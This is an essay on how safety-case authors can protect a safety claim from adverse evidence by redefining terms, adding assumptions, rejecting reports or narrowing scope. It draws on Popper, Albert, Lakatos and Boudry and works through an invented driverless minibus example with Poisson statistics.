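# Immunizing moves in safety cases: Popper's conventionalist stratagems and Hans Albert's immunization strategies applied to assurance arguments

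## What a safety case claims and how it could be refuted

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, cars, nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices, oil platforms and military equipment, and researchers have recently drafted some for frontier AI models. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to recommendations that someone be required to argue explicitly why such a plant is safe.

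Sometimes an accident or a failed test counts against a safety case after its authors have finished it. They can then give up the claim that the system is safe, or they can keep it and change something else, such as the meaning of a word or the list of events that count. Some of these changes are honest corrections, but others save the claim only because it no longer rules out what happened. The philosophers Karl Popper and Hans Albert described such rescues in science and economics. Popper called them "conventionalist stratagems", and Albert called them "immunization". From here on, an immunizing move is any change that saves a safety claim from adverse evidence by reducing what the claim rules out or what may count against it. To spot one, a reader has to know what the claim ruled out before the change.

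### Who writes it and who accepts it

The company that builds or runs the system normally writes the safety case, and a regulator or independent assessor decides whether to accept it. For example, on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation takes a safety-case approach and requires manufacturers to demonstrate the safety of their own driving systems. In Britain's pilot schemes for self-driving passenger services, the operator has to make the safety case, which according to the law firm Burges Salmon must cover remote supervision, maintenance and software updates for as long as the pilot runs. The company writing a safety case therefore usually has a stake in its acceptance, though this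 doesn't show anything about its motives.

Safety cases are supposed to change. The UK government's manual for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report and gives guidance on maintaining the case throughout the aircraft's life. So revising a safety case after bad news is not in itself a fault.

The official definitions differ on whether an argument must succeed to count as a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. *Safety case* (2023), from the British Standards Institution (BSI), requires only that the argument is "intended to justify" the conclusion. Taken literally, the ministry's wording makes a refuted safety case impossible, since an argument that fails was never a safety case. The BSI definition is the one needed here because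 it allows a safety case to be wrong.

### Claim, argument, evidence, context, assumption, defeater

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim that states the property in question, evidence about the design and construction of the system, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The argument is usually layered. The top-level claim rests on subclaims, those rest on further subclaims, and the lowest subclaims rest on evidence such as test reports or analyses.

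Hawkins gives the example of an insulin infusion pump, with the top-level claim that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use". The argument has one subclaim each for the hazards of dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. The top-level claim is close to empty by itself, because "adequately safe" and "routine use" could mean almost anything, so the context defines its terms. "Infusion pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, as defined in a guidance document. Editing any of these definitions changes what the claim asserts, even if its wording stays the same.

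The most common notation for drawing such arguments is the Goal Structuring Notation, defined in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. In this notation, an assumption is a statement that a safety case's authors deliberately leave without support, for instance that they have identified all credible hazards. In Rushby's aviation example, engineers who argue that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two need the assumption that there is no fourth mode.

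Rushby sees little difference between an assumption and any other subclaim, so on his reading an argument loses one of its supports if an assumption turns out to be false. Under the SCSC standard, a safety case's authors assert the claim only in a context where the assumption is true. If it is false, they have asserted nothing about the actual situation, so nothing that happens there can contradict them. Both readings are defensible, but only the first lets an accident count against the authors when an assumption was false.

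A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference in a safety case. The 2021 standard added a dashed arrow to show a challenge, and a cross over any element that the challenge defeats. It also warns that reviewers easily challenge sound evidence when the weak point is the inference drawn from it.

A reviewer can defeat a safety argument without refuting its conclusion. If a reviewer finds an error in the pump's infection analysis, the pump may still be safe, but its makers have lost a reason for saying so. This is possible because safety arguments are inductive. As Rushby explains, each step should strongly justify its claim but cannot prove it, and nobody can examine every circumstance the system will meet. Refuting the top-level claim requires an observation that contradicts it.

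### Falsifiability and empirical content

Popper's definition of falsifiability makes that idea exact. In the chapter "Falsifiability" of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he considers all conceivable statements that a particular thing happened at a particular place and time. He calls these basic statements, and he includes false ones and ones that contradict each other. An empirical theory divides them into those it contradicts, which are its potential falsifiers, and those it permits. A theory is falsifiable if it has at least one potential falsifier. Popper adds that the theory asserts nothing about the statements it permits, not even that they are true.

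The same test works on safety claims, such as those about a driverless minibus. "The minibus will at some point complete a trip without injuring anyone" has no potential falsifiers, because a good trip could still follow any number of bad ones. "The minibus is safe as long as nothing dangerous happens" has none either, because it is true by definition. At the other extreme, a single injury would contradict "The minibus will never injure anyone", so no sensible operator would sign it. "The minibus has at most one injury collision per million kilometres" lies between these extremes.

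A claim's empirical content is how much it rules out. A limit of one collision per million kilometres has more content than a limit of two, because every record that contradicts the looser limit also contradicts the stricter one, and some records contradict only the stricter one. Content makes a safety claim useful, because passengers and regulators learn from the claim only to the extent that it rules out something they might have feared.

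UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, which partly correspond to Popper's potential falsifiers. Each indicator attaches a measured quantity and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains that a crossed threshold falsifies the associated claim, but that the claim can also be false while every indicator stays within its limits. The indicators therefore cover only some of the observations that would contradict the claim. The comparison with Popper is an interpretation, as the paper is explaining an engineering standard. The paper also notes that violations of low-level claims are more frequent and less serious than violations of the top-level claim, because safety mechanisms and margins stop most small failures from turning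 into accidents.

Popper distinguished falsifiability, which is a matter of logic, from falsification, which depends on which reports people accept. He did not think a few stray reports were enough to falsify a theory. He asked for a reproducible effect, stated as a low-level hypothesis that others can test. For example, establishing that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo would be enough to overturn "all ravens are black".

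This requirement is more dangerous in safety than in physics, because an operator who waits for collisions to recur may injure more people, while a physicist who waits for an effect to recur only loses time. UL 4600 partly addresses this problem. Ratiu and colleagues report that under the standard, developers cannot rely only on indicators of past losses and must also use indicators that give warning before a loss occurs. An operator can also suspend a bus service while the safety claim is still undecided, since that takes much less evidence than refuting the claim.

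### A schema for safety claims, and an invented minibus

To compare different changes to a safety claim, it helps to write the claim in a form with all its adjustable parts in view:

> In every operation within domain D, if assumptions A hold, harmful events of kind H occur at a rate of at most r, judged on accepted observations O.

The schema is a reconstruction, not the wording of any standard, and the minibus example was invented to fit it exactly. Many real top-level claims, including the infusion pump's, contain no number, and it takes work to identify which events would contradict them.

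| Part of the schema | The minibus claim |
|---|---|
| D, the domain | Public roads in one town, at up to 40 km/h, by day and night, in any weather except snow and ice |
| A, the assumptions | The operator services the sensors on schedule, and a remote supervisor is on duty |
| H, the harmful events | Collisions that injure anyone, inside or outside the minibus |
| r, the limit | 1 per million kilometres |
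| O, the accepted observations | Collisions in the operator's log or in a police report |

For automated vehicles, D is called the operational design domain, the conditions (such as roads, weather and speed) in which the vehicle is designed to operate.

The minibuses have had 9 injury collisions in 3 million kilometres of service, where a fleet running at the claimed limit would average 3. A count above 3 does not by itself contradict the claim, because the number of collisions varies by chance. How strongly 9 counts against the claim depends on how often a fleet at the limit would have 9 or more.

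The usual tool for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If λ events are expected, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

With λ = 3, the probability is about 0.050 for no collisions, 0.149 for one, and 0.224 for both two and three, after which it falls. The probabilities for zero to eight collisions add up to about 0.996, which leaves about 0.004 for nine or more, or roughly one such period in 260. This is the probability of a record at least this bad if the minibus only just meets its limit, not the probability that the claim is true. If the true rate were below the limit, nine or more collisions would be even less likely, so their probability is at most about 0.004 if the claim is true.

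Strictly speaking, no count contradicts a claim about a rate. A good minibus could have nine collisions, or ninety, through extreme bad luck. A rate claim has potential falsifiers only once somebody fixes a cut-off, preferably before the buses start running. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, seven or more collisions in 3 million kilometres would count against the claim. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, it would take at least nine, which is how many the invented fleet had.

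By the same arithmetic, even a good record would have proved little. A fleet whose true injury-collision rate is exactly at the limit has a probability of about 0.05 of driving 3 million kilometres without an injury collision. A record with no injury collisions would therefore barely have met the customary 5 per cent standard as evidence that the true rate was below the limit.

It is also easy to make the claim fit the nine collisions. If r is raised to 2 per million kilometres, the expected number becomes 6 and the probability of nine or more is about 0.15, which is too high to count against the claim. Doing this openly means giving up the old claim for a weaker one. Changing what the other letters stand for can achieve a similar result less visibly.

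### Why no observation refutes the claim alone

Even if everyone agrees to treat a probability of 0.004 as too low to put down to luck, it does not follow logically that the minibus claim is false. Refutation uses modus tollens: if the theory is true, X will be observed; X is not observed; so the theory is false. But a theory seldom implies X by itself. The minibus claim predicts about three collisions or fewer only if the assumptions held, the collision records are correct, and everyone reads "injury" and "public road" in the intended sense. The prediction also needs the statistical premise that collisions occur independently and at a steady rate. The nine collisions therefore imply only that the claim or at least one of these premises is false.

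Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and held that we can test our statements against experience only all together. Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, sets out a related argument by Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos argued that many respected theories forbid an event only if no other factor interferes, so a defender can always blame an unexpected result on some interfering factor.

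The result in the minibus case has several possible explanations. The claim may be false and the minibus more dangerous than its makers thought. The operator may have neglected sensor servicing, so that A did not hold. O may be wrong because the log lists a collision in which nobody was hurt. A bruise may not count as an injury under H, or a supermarket car park may not count as a public road under D. One badly placed bus stop may have caused several of the collisions, in which case they were not independent and 0.004 is the wrong number. An engineer who raises one of these possibilities may be doing what a competent investigator should do, and the Goal Structuring Notation provides for it, since anyone may challenge a challenge under the SCSC standard.

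According to Thornton, Popper replied that the background assumptions are as open to criticism as the theory, and that investigators can often find out which hypothesis is responsible. Thornton objects that, on Popper's own account, observation reports are fallible and people accept them by decision, so no refutation can be conclusive. He concludes that Popper should have conceded the holism of Quine or Lakatos.

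Thornton has the stronger argument about certainty, because someone has to decide to accept the police report. But a safety case never needed certainty, and Popper's modest point is still very useful in practice, because most of the assumptions that could be blamed in the minibus case can be checked separately. The workshop's records show when the sensors were serviced, hospital notes show who was hurt, and a map shows where the bus was. If the sensors were serviced on time, defenders can no longer blame late servicing, and the claim becomes harder to defend. The Duhem problem lets defenders choose which assumption to blame, but some choices are better than others, and defenders still have to check the one they choose.

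The following sections apply one move at a time to the same nine collisions. Each move changes only one part of the minibus claim as stated here.

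## Popper's stratagems and Albert's immunization strategies

Conventionalist philosophers of physics saw nothing wrong with the freedom that the Duhem problem gives a theory's defenders. They held that people lay down the laws of nature, much as they lay down units of measurement, rather than discover them. For example, a conventionalist counts a clock as accurate only if it agrees with the laws of mechanics. When a clock disagrees, the conventionalist blames the clock, so no clock reading can refute mechanics. Popper drew up his list of stratagems in reply to conventionalism.

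In *Falsifiability*, Popper calls conventionalism self-contained and defensible, and he doubts that anyone will find a contradiction in it. He disagreed with conventionalists about the aim of science. The conventionalist Hugo Dingler wanted knowledge with an ultimate foundation, which anyone can have by treating theories as definitions. Popper wanted to learn something new rather than to be certain, so he welcomed an experiment that refuted a theory, even one of his own. The two attitudes seldom conflict in quiet periods, but when new experiments threaten the established theory, the conventionalist can explain the results away.

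### Popper's four stratagems

Popper lists four main ways of doing this:

1. Add an ad hoc hypothesis, meaning one whose only job is to deal with the awkward result.
2. Change a definition, so that the awkward case no longer falls under the theory's terms. Popper includes ostensive definitions, which people give by pointing at examples.
3. Doubt the experimenter. A defender can call the observations poorly supported, unscientific or not objective, or can say that the experimenter lied.
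4. Doubt the theoretician. Dingler believed that someone would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation, and a defender could question the acumen of any physicist who did not share that belief.

Popper did not think the list was complete, and he warned sociologists and psychologists in particular to watch for new stratagems. He also did not think that everyone who makes one of these moves is at fault. He says that physicists are sometimes quite right to disbelieve an experimenter, as with reports of occult phenomena.

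### Why the wording of a theory does not settle the matter

Popper accepted the conventionalists' main objection that defenders can rescue any theory by such means, so nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether it is empirical or a set of disguised definitions. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he gives the example "All swans are white". Someone who meets a black swan can give up the sentence or insist that the bird is not a swan. Insisting on this makes whiteness part of the meaning of "swan". The wording stays the same, but the sentence no longer has any potential falsifiers. Popper thought such a crude evasion would usually be dishonest.

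A theory is therefore empirical only if people handle it in a certain way. Popper's remedy is to decide in advance never to save a threatened theory by a conventionalist stratagem. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black on what happens otherwise: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." Popper defines falsifiability by potential falsifiers only after banning the stratagems. The definition depends on the ban because nobody can say which observations contradict a theory while its defenders are free to change what its words mean.

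A claim's logical form still matters, because if its wording allows no potential falsifiers, honest handling cannot supply them. But two companies could sign the minibus claim in identical words, and one could redefine "injury" after every bad month. A reader can tell the companies apart only by looking at what each did after collisions.

### The counter-rules

Popper answers each stratagem with a rule. For ad hoc hypotheses, a new hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable, meaning that the theory and the addition together rule out more than the theory did alone. Popper also asks scientists to treat any addition as an attempt to build a new system, and to judge that system by whether it would be a real advance in knowledge.

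His example of a bad addition comes from the search for the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, and light travels through it at speed c, a round trip of light along the direction of motion should take longer than an equally long round trip at right angles to it. The ratio of the two times should be

1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Michelson and Morley looked for this difference in the 1880s and did not find it. FitzGerald and Lorentz then proposed that moving bodies shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), exactly enough to cancel the expected difference. Popper objected that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and only restored the agreement between theory and experiment, whereas relativity predicted new effects.

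Popper's example, the contraction hypothesis, was a poor choice because an apparatus with arms of unequal length can test it separately. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, a study of pseudoscience, counts the hypothesis among the standard examples on which philosophers disagree.

Neptune is a better example, this time of a good addition. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory seemed to require, and astronomers saved the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In Popper's view this hypothesis was ad hoc, since its purpose was to rescue Newton's theory. But anyone with a good telescope could test it, because the hypothesis and the theory together predicted where the planet would be. Astronomers looked there and found Neptune. They later tried the same move for Mercury, whose orbit also departed from the theory's predictions, but never found the supposed planet. The second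 hypothesis was just as legitimate under Popper's rule, which requires only that an addition could fail a test.

Popper allows scientists to change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then treat the theory as modified and examine it again as if it were new. Some words, such as "movement" and "position", get their meaning from ordinary usage rather than an explicit definition, and Popper strictly forbids changing that usage secretly.

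If others can repeat an experiment, scientists must either accept it or reject it on the basis of counter-experiments; a low opinion of the experimenter is not enough. If defenders answer a theoretical objection merely by promising that someone will find the missing derivation, critics may disregard the promise.

Popper softens these rules in two ways. First, he allows people to suppose that a single observation was an error if nobody can repeat it. He regards such suppositions as harmless, and in physics they usually are, but the exemption is much broader when the observation is an accident, since nobody can responsibly repeat a fatal collision to check it. Second, when scientists discover that someone has rescued a theory by a stratagem, he asks them to test the theory again and reject it if circumstances require, rather than discard it at once.

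### Where the word "immunization" comes from

In his autobiography, Popper calls his own phrase "conventionalist stratagem" a very clumsy term and credits the German philosopher Hans Albert with the replacement, "immunization against criticism", citing a book Albert published in 1967. While the autobiography was in proof, the philosopher David Miller pointed out to him that Arthur Pap had already used "immunization" in this way in an essay published in 1963, so Albert may not have been the first to do so.

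Popper used the new word "immunization" broadly. He says the hypothesis of an outer planet, Neptune, immunized Newton's theory, and he warns against excluding all immunizations. That hypothesis added to what the theory ruled out, so it was not an immunizing move in the narrower sense. Popper makes the same distinction in different terms, since his general rule is not to accept "content-decreasing manoeuvres".

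Popper gives Marx's theory of revolution as one example of a theory losing content. On Popper's reading, Marx held that change runs in a fixed order, from the means of production through social conditions to political power and finally to ideas. In Russia political power changed first, and the new rulers then set about changing the means of production from above. Marx's defenders reinterpreted the theory to say that economic motives and class struggle pervade social life. Nothing that happened in Russia contradicts this version, but it no longer specifies the order of events that made the original theory refutable. Historians may well dispute this reading of Marx, but the example is still a clear case of defenders keeping a theory's name and vocabulary while giving up its prediction.

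### Albert on if-clauses and then-clauses

Albert had studied economics and developed his version of the problem in that field. His 1963 essay "Model Platonism" criticises economists who build models and then protect them from experience. It contains a simple logical point that is missing from Popper's list and is the most useful tool for safety claims.

Many laws have the form "if P, then Q". Only one kind of case contradicts such a statement, a case where P holds and Q does not:

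falsifiers of "if P, then Q" = cases of P and not-Q

Adding a condition R to the if-clause of "if P, then Q" makes that clause more specific, but the statement as a whole then rules out less. Only cases where P and R hold and Q fails contradict "if P and R, then Q", so cases where R fails no longer count against it. Adding to the then-clause makes the statement rule out more, because "if P, then Q and S" is false whenever P holds and either Q or S fails.

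One example is the law "if the price of butter rises, people buy less butter". If we add "and incomes stay the same" to the if-clause, towns where incomes changed can no longer be counterexamples. Changing the then-clause to "people buy at least 5 per cent less butter" adds possible counterexamples, because a 3 per cent fall now contradicts the law. A statement has no content if its if-clause can never be true or its then-clause is true whatever happens.

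The minibus claim has the same structure. The domain D and the assumptions A belong to the if-clause, while the harmful events H and the limit r belong to the then-clause. An engineer who excludes night driving narrows D, and one who adds a maintenance condition adds to A. Logically, both changes make the if-clause more restrictive, so the claim rules out less. Either change may still be sensible.

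#### The law of demand

According to the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists normally add the proviso "other things being equal", which is reasonable because a price rise that coincides with a large rise in incomes is not a fair test of the law. Albert complained that economists often do not say which other things must stay equal.

Suppose butter becomes more expensive and people buy more of it. A defender of the law of demand can say that margarine became more expensive too or, if it did not, that perhaps the weather changed or a newspaper praised butter. Something relevant has always changed somewhere, so an unspecified proviso can excuse every failure. Albert called this an alibi, and a condition that works this way is an alibi clause. A law with ten stated conditions has little content, but it can still fail when all ten hold. If the proviso is unspecified,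 nobody can establish that its conditions held, so the law has no content.

The obvious way to repair the open proviso is to list the conditions it covers. Economists who did this usually included incomes, the prices of other goods, and the needs or tastes of the buyers. Statistics offices measure incomes and prices, but needs are harder to measure, and Albert's point is that a defender can use them to protect the law. For example, someone who sees butter sales rise with the price can say that people's need for butter must have grown. If the only evidence for that change is the rise in sales, the defender has used the law's failure to show that the law did not apply. The explicit condition then protects the law as completely as the vague proviso did.

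Albert wanted an independent test of whether needs had changed, one that did not rely on the purchases that the law is supposed to predict. A survey taken before the price rise might do. He did not conclude that needs never change or that economists should leave them out. He complained that economists were reluctant to pursue such tests because doing so led into social psychology. The same demand applies to any assumption in a safety case. If the collision itself is the only sign that an operator neglected the minibus's sensors, the maintenance assumption serves as an excuse for the safety case's failure.

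#### The quantity theory of money

A different loss of content occurs when a theory turns into an identity, an equation that is true by definition. The quantity theory of money relates prices to the amount of money in circulation. Economists often write it as

M · V = P · T

where M is the stock of money, V is its velocity (how often an average unit changes hands in a year), P is the price level, and T is the volume of transactions. If V and T stay roughly constant, doubling the money stock must double prices. That is a bold prediction, and prices can contradict it.

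Now suppose an economist measures the money stock M, the price level P and the volume of transactions T, and calculates velocity V as P · T / M. If a country has 100 billion crowns in circulation and spends 500 billion a year, V is 5. If the central bank then doubles the money stock and spending rises only to 600 billion, V becomes 3 and the equation M · V = P · T still holds. It would also have held if spending had tripled or collapsed, because V is defined to make it hold. The equation alone therefore has no potential falsifiers. To make it a theory again, the economist has to add a statement about velocity that could be false, for instance that V will stay between 4.5 and 5.5.

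The identity helps economists organise their figures, much as other identities help accountants. But the equation's perfect record doesn't support a theory about prices. Popper's point about logical form applies here, because the same four letters express both the theory and the identity, so a reader has to find out how the economist obtained V to tell which one is meant.

#### Stopping points

Albert's later *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968) takes the argument beyond economics. He argued that anyone who tries to justify a statement completely must give reasons for the reasons without end, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere. He called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. In practice people stop, and Albert objected to placing the stopping point beyond criticism, which makes it a dogma. By this standard, safety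 engineers may leave an assumption unsupported, as the Goal Structuring Notation allows, provided they remain willing to reopen it.

### Lakatos on monsters and exceptions

Imre Lakatos found similar manoeuvres in mathematics, where one can see exactly what each of them does. His *Proofs and Refutations* is a dialogue between a teacher and a class about a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's. For any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, take the number of corners V, subtract the number of edges E, and add the number of faces F. The conjecture is that

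V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One reply is that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and that any sensible definition of "polyhedron" would exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The defender keeps the conjecture's wording but changes what "polyhedron" means, which is Popper's stratagem of altering a definition. The change often looks like a clarification, because nobody had needed to define the term so precisely before. This makes monster-barring hard to judge, since sometimes a strange case does reveal that a definition was unclear.

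Another reply is to admit that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and an exception, and to restate the conjecture for polyhedra without cavities. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. It is more candid than monster-barring, since everyone can see that the new conjecture covers less. But excluding exceptions one at a time gives no reason to think that there are no more. A picture frame with flat faces, for example, has no cavity, yet its count comes to 0. A cautious defender may therefore claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula is true of those, but it is also true of many dented solids, so the restriction excludes cases where the formula holds as well as cases where it fails.

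Lakatos also describes monster-adjustment, in which the defender reinterprets the counterexample until it agrees with the conjecture. A certain star-shaped solid has 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals −6. If each visible triangle counts as a face, the same solid has 32 corners, 90 edges and 60 faces, and the result is 2, as the conjecture requires. The defender has redescribed the observation while keeping the definition of "polyhedron" and the range of the conjecture the same.

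Exception-barring narrows the scope of a theory, which is not one of Popper's four stratagems. Albert's analysis does cover it, because "polyhedra without cavities" is a fuller if-clause than "polyhedra". Lakatos preferred a more demanding response than any of these replies, which was to go back to the proof, find the step that fails for the counterexample, and make that step a condition of the theorem. The theorem still becomes narrower, but the proof now explains why the excluded cases are different.

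### Boudry and Braeckman's five types

Popper and Albert were mainly concerned with theories that had once been open to refutation. Boudry and Johan Braeckman studied belief systems such as astrology, parapsychology and psychoanalysis, whose believers persist despite much contrary evidence. Boudry and Braeckman sort the devices that protect these systems into five types, without claiming that the list is exhaustive.

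In the type they call conceptual equivocations and moving targets, a statement has several possible meanings and its defenders choose among them after the event. A horoscope can come true literally or metaphorically, so readers remember the striking hits and hardly notice the misses. In a related device, the deflationary revision, a defender withdraws to a weaker meaning under pressure. After Christ failed to return as predicted in 1873–74, Jehovah's Witnesses said he had returned invisibly. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared one version of this to a motte and bailey, a medieval stone tower surrounded by open land. The defender prefers the open land, a bold and attractive claim, but retreats to the tower, a dull but safe one, when a critic attacks. Unlike someone making an ordinary concession, the defender returns to the bold claim once the critic has gone.

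Postdiction means inferring a hidden cause only from the effects it is supposed to explain. Freud held that healthy people have the same repressed wishes as neurotic patients, and that a "quantitative factor" determines who falls ill. He admitted that this factor could be estimated only after the illness appeared. The magician James Randi once asked a water diviner why he left his failures out of his success rate. The man replied that his powers were not working on those occasions, and that he counted only the cases in which he was divining, not guessing. Both explanations have the fault that Albert found in the constancy of needs, since nobody can check the hidden condition except by looking at the result.

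Conspiracy thinking turns adverse evidence into support. If documents contradict the theory, the conspirators must have forged them, and a convincing forgery is taken as evidence of their power. The same reasoning can explain why critics disagree. Freud wrote that people who judge psychoanalysis resist it because of their own repressions and disguise this resistance as intellectual objections. Some Marxists attribute criticism to bourgeois class consciousness. In both cases, the defender can explain the critic's motives without answering the criticism.

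Defenders can also change the rules of the debate. Some advocates of alternative medicine say that every patient is unique, so a trial comparing groups of patients cannot measure what the treatment does. If one accepts this, no trial result can count against the treatment, and its advocates never have to find a mistake in any particular trial.

The last type is the invisible escape clause, an unobservable factor that accounts for exactly the results one would expect if the theory were false. Some parapsychologists say that sceptical observers give off a negative psychic force that cancels the effect under study. Careful observers would then detect no psychic powers, just as they would if none existed. According to Boudry, one sign of such a clause is that people use it only when they need it. An astrologer brings up the position of the stars at conception when a prediction from a birth date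 fails, but not when it succeeds.

The five types overlap. Freud's quantitative factor appears under both postdiction and escape clauses, with no obvious way to choose between them, so the classification works better as a collection of recognisable patterns than as a set of separate categories. Boudry also mentions cherry-picking data, attacking the messenger and discrediting the methods behind unwelcome results, but leaves them out of the classification as philosophically uninteresting. That may be right for a philosopher, but these tactics matter to a safety reviewer at least as much as the more exotic ones, because they determine which reports reach the argument.

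### Added protection and built-in protection

The most valuable part of this work for safety claims is Boudry's distinction between immunizing strategies and epistemic defence mechanisms. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief system, while an epistemic defence mechanism is a structural feature of the belief system itself. He compares immunizing strategies to vaccination, as opposed to the body's own immune system.

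Nothing in astrology requires vague predictions, so an astrologer who writes vaguely is using a strategy. Freud's explanation of his critics' objections, by contrast, follows from his theory. If people repress their wishes and disguise the repression, we should expect them to resist being told so. A psychoanalyst who says this about a critic is applying the theory without adding anything to it.

The line between the two is not sharp. An excuse that defenders invent for one failure can become standard doctrine, as with the claim that psychic forces are elusive by nature. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum insisted that critics should separate a theory from the stubbornness of its supporters. Boudry agrees where this is possible, but replies that often nobody has the authority to say which claims belong to the theory and which are excuses.

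Immunizing moves are easier to detect in safety cases than in psychoanalysis, because a safety case has an issue date and defines many of its terms. If its authors change the definition of "injury" in the third issue, a reviewer can find the change by comparing that issue with the second. But this comparison only reveals protection added after the first issue. If the first issue already left "injury" undefined, or assumed that the operator would act "appropriately", the authors can explain away every later accident without editing a word. This built-in immunity does not appear in the revision history. A reviewer can find it only by asking, before any accident, what would count against the claim.

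Boudry uses words such as "strategy" and "manoeuvre" throughout. These words suggest a plan, but Boudry warns that believers need not be deliberating at all, because the structure of a belief system can make the convenient answer seem natural. The same caution applies when describing engineers this way. An alibi clause has the same effect on a safety claim whether its author was cunning, hurried or unable to think of a better wording.

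### Where each move changes a safety claim

Popper was writing about physics, Albert about economics and Lakatos about mathematics, so applying their moves to a safety claim requires interpretation. The schema for the minibus claim helps because most of the moves change one identifiable part of it. The table below has no row for the limit r because everyone can read that number, so it would be hard to raise it unnoticed.

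Albert's logic treats assumptions (row A) and domain (row D) alike, but they differ in practice because of when people can check them. A passenger can usually see before a trip whether it is snowing, whereas an investigator may learn only after a collision whether the remote supervisor was paying attention. Defenders can therefore use an assumption to explain away a particular failure, whereas if they narrow the domain, the operator also learns where not to drive.

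Attacks on a critic change none of the letters. The claim still rules out exactly what it did before, but an objection to it is no longer considered.

| Part affected | The move | Popper's list | Albert and Lakatos | Types found in pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, the harmful events | Redefine a term so that the event no longer counts as harm | Altered definitions | Theory turned into an identity; monster-barring | Moving targets, including deflationary revisions |
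| A, the assumptions | Add a condition that can take the blame for the failure | Ad hoc hypotheses | Unspecified "other things being equal"; constancy of needs with no independent test | Postdiction; invisible escape clauses |
| O, the accepted observations | Reject or reinterpret the report, or reject the method behind it | Doubt about the experimenter | Monster-adjustment | Changing the rules; treating adverse evidence as forged |
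| D, the domain | Withdraw the claim from the conditions in which the failure occurred | Not listed | A fuller if-clause; exception-barring | Not a separate type |
| The critic | Question the critic's competence or motives, or promise an answer later | Doubt about the theoretician | Not a separate form | Explaining why critics disbelieve |

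## Redefining the terms of a safety claim

Suppose another driver was at fault in five of the nine minibus collisions. In one of them, a van hit the back of the minibus at a stop and injured two passengers. An engineer at the operating company suggests that the safety claim was only ever about the minibus's own driving, so "collision" should mean a collision that the minibus caused. Only four collisions then count, and the operator can keep claiming that the minibus has at most one injury collision per million kilometres.

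Nine collisions counted against the claim until the engineer redefined one of its words, which excluded five of them. The wording of the claim stayed the same, so passengers who read it before and after the change would think that the operator was making the same promise.

The redefinition makes a large difference. For a fleet exactly at the limit, the probability of nine or more collisions in 3 million kilometres is about 0.004. The probability of four or more is about 0.35, which is too high to count against the claim.

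But that calculation compares a count under the new definition with a limit set under the old one. Suppose the makers took the limit of one per million from the record of ordinary buses, and those buses had caused half of their own injury collisions. The comparable limit for collisions that the minibus caused is then 0.5 per million kilometres. A fleet at that limit would average 1.5 such collisions over the same distance, and its probability of having four or more is about 0.066, slightly above the customary 5 per cent cut-off. The probability of five or more is about 0.019, so the result depends on who decides which vehicle caused each collision.

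The engineer's definition is reasonable for some purposes, since a programmer who wants to improve the driving software should know which collisions it caused. But if the minibus brakes so sharply that cars keep running into it, the other drivers may be legally at fault every time, and passengers still get hurt. Under Popper's rule for changed definitions, an operator who adopts the narrower definition should publish a new claim with its own limit and test the record against that limit.

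### When "safe" means that the paperwork is complete

A definition can also protect a claim from the start. Engineers commonly keep a list of hazards and close each entry once they have dealt with it. Suppose the minibus company defines "safe" to mean that it has closed every hazard it identified. The list covers pedestrians, cyclists and failed sensors, but nobody thought of a wheelchair rolling forward when the minibus brakes. If a passenger is injured this way, the company can still correctly call the minibus safe by its own definition.

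This claim has potential falsifiers, because an auditor could refute it by finding an open entry in the list. But they are all in the company's records, so nothing that happens on the road could refute it. The claim's good record is therefore no evidence about the outcomes people care about, just as with the equation that holds because economists calculate velocity from its other terms. The definition also rewards poor work, since a team that identifies fewer hazards has fewer to close.

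The company can fix this by defining "safe" in terms of injuries and keeping the closed list as evidence. It then needs to assume that the list contains all the credible hazards. The wheelchair accident shows that this assumption was false, so the company has to revise its argument.

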